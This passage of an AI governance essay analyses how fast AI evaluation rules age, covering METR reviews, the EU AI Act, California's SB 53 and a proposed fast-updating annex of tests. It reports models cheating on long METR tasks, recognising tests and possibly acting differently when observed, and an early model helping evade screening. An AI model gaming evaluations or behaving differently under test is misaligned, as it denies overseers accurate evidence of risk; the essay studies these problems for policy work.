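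These signs are hard to interpret. A model may behave the same way elsewhere even if its output mentions a possible test, and it may detect a test without mentioning it. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a scenario that passes as real use with one model may not with the next. An evaluation of behaviour can therefore become unreliable after a single model release, even if no model has come close to a perfect score.

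Evaluations also fail for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified partly because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, and partly because some of the solutions were in models' training data. Models also cheat, and Metavert reports that on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

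A model can change during testing. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The testing improved the model, but SecureBio had only a week with the updated launch candidates. It received them on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

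### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR researchers assessed whether evidence of this kind supported Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

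They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already warned that evaluation awareness weakened the company's alignment assessment.

The October conclusion will soon be out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that argument weakens with every more capable release, and the reviewers doubted the methods that would have to replace it. Their review was fairly light, however. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and a longer investigation might have found stronger evidence in either direction.

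### The parts of an evaluation that age slowly

Some parts of an evaluation don't need replacing every year. METR used the same method for its second suite of tasks as for its first. It timed people on the tasks, fitted the same kind of curve, and kept the tasks it used to adapt its software to a model separate from those it used for the final score. Without this basic experimental control, a tester could tune the setup until the score looked right. The method becomes harder to apply, however, when nobody can time people on the longest tasks.

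Standards of statistical reporting change slowly too. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A statistician could have raised the same points decades ago. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared later.

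Testers' independence depends on contracts, so it can improve or worsen without any change in the technology. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment and with ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

Evaluators have gained wider access, but not everything they find is published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to much of its internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it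 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind either document.

Newer terms for outside testers go further. A Japanese news site reported that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). A rule could keep terms like these unchanged for years, because a tester needs the same freedom to publish its findings whichever model it examines.

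### What Article 55 of the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to evaluate "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly capable models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under Article 55, providers must evaluate such models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

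The wording of Article 55 lets the standard change without an amendment, so a test that was state of the art in March 2025 may no longer satisfy the article in December 2026. But because the Act does not name any test, a provider and the Commission may disagree about what the state of the art was on the day a model was released.

"Standardised" and "state of the art" are also in tension, because a standards body needs years to agree on a protocol and the best testers may have abandoned it by then. If the best available methods cannot detect a serious risk, as METR feared, a provider could use all of them and still release a dangerous model. The duties to assess and reduce risk are supposed to cover that case.

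### The Code of Practice and its review

Until harmonised standards exist, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets Article 55.

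The Code's chapter on safety and security turns the short phrase in the Act into more specific duties. Signatories promise:

- to carry out evaluations that are at least state of the art, including some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour
- to design them so that the results are valid, apply outside the test and can be reproduced
- to try hard enough to bring out a model's real abilities, and to reduce the risk that it deceives the testers
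- to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found

The Code does not require any particular benchmark. Most of its requirements concern the slow-changing parts of an evaluation, such as controls and independence, so a benchmark such as Cybench could stop being useful without making the Code obsolete. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their methods when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This partly addresses METR's concern, although nobody knows how large the margin should be to account for evaluation awareness.

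The rules and documents that build on Article 55 have different timetables:

| Document | Who updates it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Parliament and Council, after a Commission review | Review due by August 2029, then every four years |
| Code of Practice | Drafted and revised with the AI Office's help | At least every two years |
| A signatory's safety framework | The company | Assessment at least every 12 months |
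| Report on a signatory's most capable model | The company | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has only soft powers over the Code itself. Article 56 instructs it to "encourage and facilitate" review and adaptation, particularly as standards emerge. If the Code were reviewed every two years, the first review would be due by July 2027. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the tasks that models can complete would become about a hundred times longer between reviews, from a working week to about two working years.

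The Commission has firmer powers elsewhere. It can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's information is insufficient or there are signs of a systemic risk. The AI Office could use a new test as soon as one exists, so this may be the fastest way for the EU to apply a better method, but it works one model at a time and requires staff who can keep up with the developers.

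### Late standards and the changes of 2026

European standards are supposed to provide more certainty than the Code. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas. These standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, not the models covered by Article 55, but they are still the best evidence of how quickly European standardisation can respond to AI.

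| Step | Planned | Actual or revised |
|---|---|---|
| All the requested standards | 30 April 2025 | First draft out for public comment on 30 October 2025; main standards then expected in late 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first draft reached public comment six months after all of the standards were due. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up the work by using small drafting groups and skipping a final vote where possible. Even on the revised schedule, the main standards would be finished more than three years after the request. METR used two evaluation suites in that time.

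In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems because companies still had no standards to follow. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 on the later dates in the table. The postponement left the evaluation duty in Article 55 in place. That duty could start on time because it did not depend on a finished standard, and the Code came out just before the duty began.

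### California's annual review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators and take account of national and international standards. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

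By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Any changes it recommends take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

SB 53 leaves the content of the evaluations largely to the companies. A yearly review is frequent enough to replace an outdated test, but a company can also use it to weaken its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over such a change. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary flexibility. SB 53 would require a company to explain such a change publicly,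 but not to get approval for it.

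## Whether a review process of this kind could keep pace with AI evaluation

California's review is yearly, while the EU aims to review each BREF every eight years. Even so, rules that change once a year could rest on tests of models far weaker than those on sale. Suppose D is the age of the data at publication, P is the time allowed for compliance and C is the time until the next version. As with emission permits, the evidence behind a requirement then ages from D + P to D + P + C while the requirement is in force.

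### The lag formula with AI values

| Case | D | C | P | Age of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions values, eight-year cycle | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years | 8–16 years |
| AI, optimistic | 3 months | 1 year | 3 months | 6–18 months |
| AI, optimistic, new models only | 3 months | 1 year | None | 3–15 months |

If an AI requirement followed the same timeline as the emissions values and took effect in December 2026, it would rest on data from 2018 or earlier. METR's time-horizon series starts with models from 2019, so the requirement would not reflect any of the models in it.

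The second row assumes a process much faster than anything in Seville, where operators had about six months just to fill in the ceramics questionnaires. The third row treats a model about to be released like a new plant, which gets no transition period. The third row is more realistic for AI because developers replace their best models every few months.

If capability doubles every T months, evidence that is L months old trails the best current models by this factor:

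gap = 2^(L/T)

The table compares METR's latest doubling time with the two earlier estimates:

| Doubling time | 3 months old | 6 months old | 15 months old | 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 18 | 32 |
| 129 days (after 2023) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12 | 19 |
| 7 months (since 2019) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

A gap of 32 means the best models can complete tasks 32 times as long as the tested models could. Actual results give a rough check. In April 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 could handle tasks of about 110 minutes, and 19 months later the best models could handle about a working week. If that is 40 hours, task length grew 22-fold, doubling every 4.3 months on average. The second row therefore fits the recent past better, while the first applies if the latest pace continues.

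A test can tolerate some gap if it starts out much too hard for current models. METR's earlier suite could measure tasks almost nine times as long as o3 could manage, so at the latest doubling time it had about 11 months before models caught up. A yearly review would be too slow even for that suite, because the gap would reach tenfold by the end of each year even with instant data and no compliance period. Keeping the gap below fourfold would require C, D and P to add up to less than about seven months.

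These factors measure the length of software tasks, not danger, and the doubling time may not apply to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four metrics, a test that allows models only five attempts at working code and no external tools. This may be because recent training has not focused on such conditions. Naam adds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

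METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger human experts, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this. Fithian found that some doublings of task length add less difficulty than others, but this matters less here because difficulty is nearly flat only between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the tasks that matter now take hours or days. For evidence eight years old, the formula gives a gap of more than 100 million, which shows only that nobody should apply it over such a long period.

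### What each part of the emissions system would need

Speed is only one condition, because each part of the emissions system also relies on features of industrial plants that AI may lack. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* comes close to proposing a BAT-style standard for AI. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act's duties with the rule in safety law that companies must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and sets out tests for what counts as state-of-the-art protection. The counterparts below go further and are analogies, not existing law or published proposals:

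| Part of the emissions system | AI counterpart | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data from many plants | Results of the same evaluation methods on many models | Enough comparable results that testers can share |
| Consensus among experts | A panel that decides which methods are state of the art | Independent experts who can see the evidence |
| INCITE, the innovation centre | A centre that checks new evaluation methods | Staff, and access to the newest models |
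| Strictest achievable limit | A duty to run the most searching evaluation the developer can | Someone who can check what was achievable |
| Partial review | Replacement of one test at a time | Tests that do not depend on one another |
| Exemption for testing | A trial period for a new method | Harm that the tester can contain |
| Transformation plan | Advance notice of coming models | Developers who tell the regulator early |

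#### Data from a handful of companies

The range for suspended solids from chemical plants came from about 72 data points, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If there are five, the best-performing 12% of sources, which the US rule uses to set limits, would be less than one company. Testers can run a single model as many times as their budget allows, and METR does about 1,000 runs for each one. More runs make the estimate for that model more precise, but they provide little information about how another company's model would behave.

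Confidentiality is a bigger problem for AI developers than for factories. A working group can use anonymous plant data because there are many plants, but with only five developers, readers could often guess whose results they were seeing. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator could require at least this much disclosure in every assessment, though other developers would still be unable to check the results.

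Models may also behave differently when they are tested. A chimney emits the same gas whether or not there is a probe in it, although its operator may run the furnace more carefully on the day of the test. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to METR's *Notes*, they found that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. If models' reactions to tests bias every run, collecting more data would not remove that bias.

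A working group could partly avoid this problem by collecting data on evaluation methods instead of on models. Researchers could train 20 models to hide a particular ability, then count how many each method exposes. If one method exposed 15 and another 8, the group could compare the methods by measured performance, as it does with filters. But an ability that researchers train a model to hide may be easier to find than one that becomes hidden in ordinary training, so 15 out of 20 would be an upper estimate.

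#### Experts, and a centre to support them

Much of the expertise in AI evaluation is in the companies that need good results. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for its ASL-4 risk tier. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no and may well have been right, but the answer affected their employer.

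In Seville, industry experts face national authorities and environmental groups who have seen much of the same data. An AI panel would need outside members with similar access. Even then, it might not reach consensus quickly. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The panel would lose less time if it voted and recorded dissent, as the Seville working groups do by recording split views.

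A standing centre like INCITE could do some of the checking in advance. Its main constraint would be capacity, judging by METR, which skips some releases. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. If five developers each released a model every 75 days, there would be about 24 models a year. At METR's one to two weeks per evaluation, evaluating them all would take between 24 and 49 weeks. One team could just about run one existing suite on every model, but would have little time left to check new methods. Several teams working in parallel could keep up, so the obstacles are mainly money and access.

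The centre would also have to avoid INCITE's mistake of letting suppliers rate their own techniques. It could do this by accepting a new evaluation only after an outside team had used it on a model the evaluation's designers had never seen.

#### The duty to do the best achievable

The strictest-limit rule may be the easiest part to transfer to AI evaluation, because developers' obligations can become stricter without a new document. If a developer's researchers have a better way of bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, the developer would have to use it before release, even if the official method had not been updated for a year. Article 55 of the AI Act already partly does this by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

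It would be hard to prove that a developer had tested its AI thoroughly enough. Someone writing a permit for a cement kiln has a published emissions range and knows that other kilns have reached its strict end. No such range exists for how thoroughly a developer searched for a dangerous ability, and a less thorough search gives a more reassuring result. A regulator could partly solve this by borrowing the EEB's idea that one country's findings on a pollutant should count for the whole EU by default. Once one developer or outside tester had shown that a method works, every other developer would have to use it or explain why not. But this would reward developers for publishing weak methods and hiding strong ones, unless regulators could also see which methods they use internally.

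#### Revising one test at a time

Partial revision suits AI evaluation better than it suits steelmaking. Article 21 of the IED may require authorities to reconsider a whole permit when the Commission has changed only one chapter of a reference document, but an AI rule could give each test its own expiry date. A regulator could then replace a saturated hacking test without changing the tests for biological risks.

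Replacing tests one by one has two limits. Scores from the old and new tests are not directly comparable, so testers have to run both on some of the same models for a while. Evaluation awareness (models recognizing that they are being tested) can also undermine many tests at once, in which case replacing them individually would achieve little.

#### Trial periods and advance notice

A plant can get 30 months to try an emerging technique. In AI, that would be more than eight doublings at the latest rate, so a comparable trial could last three months at most. A sensible version of the trial would let a developer use a new evaluation method alongside the required one and report both results. If the new method finds more, the regulator could adopt it.

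An exemption from safety measures would be riskier. Testers sometimes need a model without its usual safeguards, as SecureBio did when it examined GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological filters off. A plant's excess emissions stop when its trial ends, but a capable model with internet access could do irreversible harm. In a September 2026 note listed by METR, Haskins and colleagues examined a monitor that blocks a model's dangerous actions one by one during evaluations. They set out the conditions under which it would work and the gaps that remained. Until those gaps are closed, such tests should be run in isolated systems.

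Advance notice could help AI evaluators more than transformation plans would have helped Seville, because building hard tests takes so long. If testers need m months to build a suite and want it to last n months, the longest tasks should take a person about:

H = h × 2^((m + n)/T)

Here h is the best model's horizon when work on the suite begins. If h is 40 hours, and the suite takes six months to build and stays useful for a year, H is 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. Few organisations could pay people to attempt many tasks of that length, so testers will need to know which abilities matter most in the next models. Developers have this information months before release and could share it with a regulator in confidence. METR researchers have also rehearsed for future models without this information. In March 2026, Kwa described an exercise in which they simulated having models with a horizon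 of about 200 hours.

### Two regimes that change requirements quickly

Elsewhere, governments do update technical requirements within months or days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have already exploited. A new directive of 10 June 2026 gives civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious ones by repairing the software, disabling it or taking it off the internet. Satter reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026) that hackers' use of AI is part of the reason for the short deadline.

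Four questions determine how long an agency has, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*:

- Is the system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadline can change if the answers change, for instance when an agency takes the system off the internet. Lower-risk flaws can wait, which frees staff for the urgent ones.

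In October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies a short deadline to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the deadline on a Tuesday, while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

The framework changes more slowly than its entries. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to adopt the new repair timetable, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, announced that it would make matching rules compulsory by the same date.

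The yearly update of influenza vaccines is slower but works in a similar way. Laboratories around the world track circulating viruses, and the World Health Organization recommends strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Manufacturers put the new strains into vaccines they already know how to make. Regulators normally accept the change without a new large efficacy trial.

| | Exploited software flaws | Influenza vaccine | AI evaluation |
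|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The duty to repair | The vaccine platform and how regulators assess it | The duty to evaluate |
| What changes | Entries in the catalogue | Virus strains | Tests |
| What the decision rests on | Evidence of an attack | Which strains are spreading | Whether a test still measures the risk |
| What happens next | Repair or disconnect | Produce the new strains | Often no replacement is ready |

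Both regimes are fast because officials settle the hard questions beforehand and leave only a narrow one for each update. Both also tolerate mistakes. In some years the vaccine matches the circulating viruses poorly, but health authorities still prefer that risk to waiting for certainty. CISA also has the advantage of giving orders to other parts of the same government rather than to companies that might sue, though according to SecurityWeek, CISA's previous rules did not penalise agencies that missed their deadlines.

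Whether a new AI evaluation is good enough is a much broader question than whether someone has exploited a flaw. It is also broader than whether an old evaluation has stopped working. A regulator could address that narrower question by keeping a catalogue of failed evaluations and listing a test when the best models solve nearly all of it, when its answers turn up in training data or when models reliably recognise it. Developers could no longer cite a listed test as evidence that a model is safe. SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have qualified for the catalogue by February 2026.

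Such a catalogue would share a gap with CISA's. The US guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before the agency lists them, or flaws that have no repair. An AI regulator would likewise list some failed tests before anyone had a better test. In the meantime, the developer would have to rely on other evidence or stronger safeguards, or delay the release.

### Stable duties with a fast annex

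The way these regimes separate a lasting duty from a changing list suggests a layered design for AI:

| Layer | Contents | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Duty to evaluate before release, experimental controls, outside testers' access and freedom to publish, safety margins | Every few years |
| Annex of methods | Accepted tests for each risk, each with an expiry date | Every three months |
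| Catalogue of failed tests | Tests that no longer count as evidence | Within days |

If the data for the annex are one month old at publication and developers have one month to comply, the evidence would be two to five months old. At the latest doubling time, the gap would be a factor of about 1.5 to 2.6, which is small enough for an evaluation suite with some room for scores to improve.

The main argument for this design is that the two kinds of rule have opposite weaknesses. A specific rule, such as a list of required tests, is easy to enforce but quickly goes out of date, and companies may comply with it without serving its purpose. A broad duty lasts longer but is less clear to companies and more expensive for regulators to enforce. Under a combined system, the annex gives companies something definite to follow, and the broad duty still applies when the annex is wrong. Expiry dates would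 also prevent a repeat of the steel conclusions of 2012.

A law can also choose how far ahead of common practice the broad duty should be. German courts distinguish three levels, according to *AI at work* (2021). The least demanding covers only rules that experts generally accept. This would be too slow for AI, because a test may have stopped working by the time most experts accept it. The next is the "state of the art", the wording the AI Act uses. The most demanding, the "state of science and technology", would oblige developers to use methods that have appeared only in research. That may be justified for the most dangerous abilities, but it would force developers to act on findings that nobody has repeated.

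The law must also set a criterion for which developers the duties apply to, and that criterion can become outdated too. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for when a rule relies on a proxy, such as the computing power used in training, and fails because technology changes and the proxy no longer tracks the risk. A regulator could update the criterion, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, warned that this might be difficult. It suggested regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as US law regulates companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. This would fit the layered design well, since a company's duties could stay the same from one model to the next.

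### Objections to a fast annex

Faster review leaves less time for scrutiny, a problem EU lawyers already raise with harmonised standards. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that standards can have a value similar to law, although no parliament debates them and the Official Journal does not print their full text. An annex that changes every three months would get even less debate than the standards it criticises. One remedy is to let a new test apply at once but lapse after six months unless a committee of member states confirms it. Legislators would still make the decisions about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, and experts would choose only the instruments.

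Capture, in which companies come to control the body that regulates them, is harder to prevent. With so few developers, each could propose tests that its own models pass, and officials might depend on those companies for data and for their next job. BREFs face the same pressure, but they involve dozens of companies with different plants, which watch one another. The Seville rule that industry can supply evidence but not vote on the conclusions would be worth copying. Regulators would also need to pay outside testers themselves. METR did one of its 2026 assessments without payment, which protects it from the pressure that comes with being paid, but unpaid work is a poor basis for a permanent legal duty.

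A fast annex also creates legal uncertainty. If it changes while a developer is testing a model, the developer may not know which version applies. A fair rule would keep the version in force when testing starts valid for up to three months, though this makes P longer. It also matters whether the annex is binding. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice as non-binding, but as the most authoritative reading short of a court ruling. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) finds no uniform hierarchy among the bodies that work out the Act's details, which include standards organisations and the AI Office. A binding annex would settle which document prevails, but companies could then challenge each update in court, which might slow the annex down as much as a Seville review would.

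Finally, a published test can leak into training data, and a developer can train a model for it even without seeing the answers. Dust measurements at a factory, by contrast, stay accurate even if everyone knows how inspectors take them. The annex would therefore have to set out the method and scoring rules but keep the tasks secret. METR already runs its private tasks on open models only through providers that keep no data. A company cannot easily contest a bad result on a task it has never seen, but an independent body could examine disputed tasks in private, and the regulator could publish them once it had retired them.
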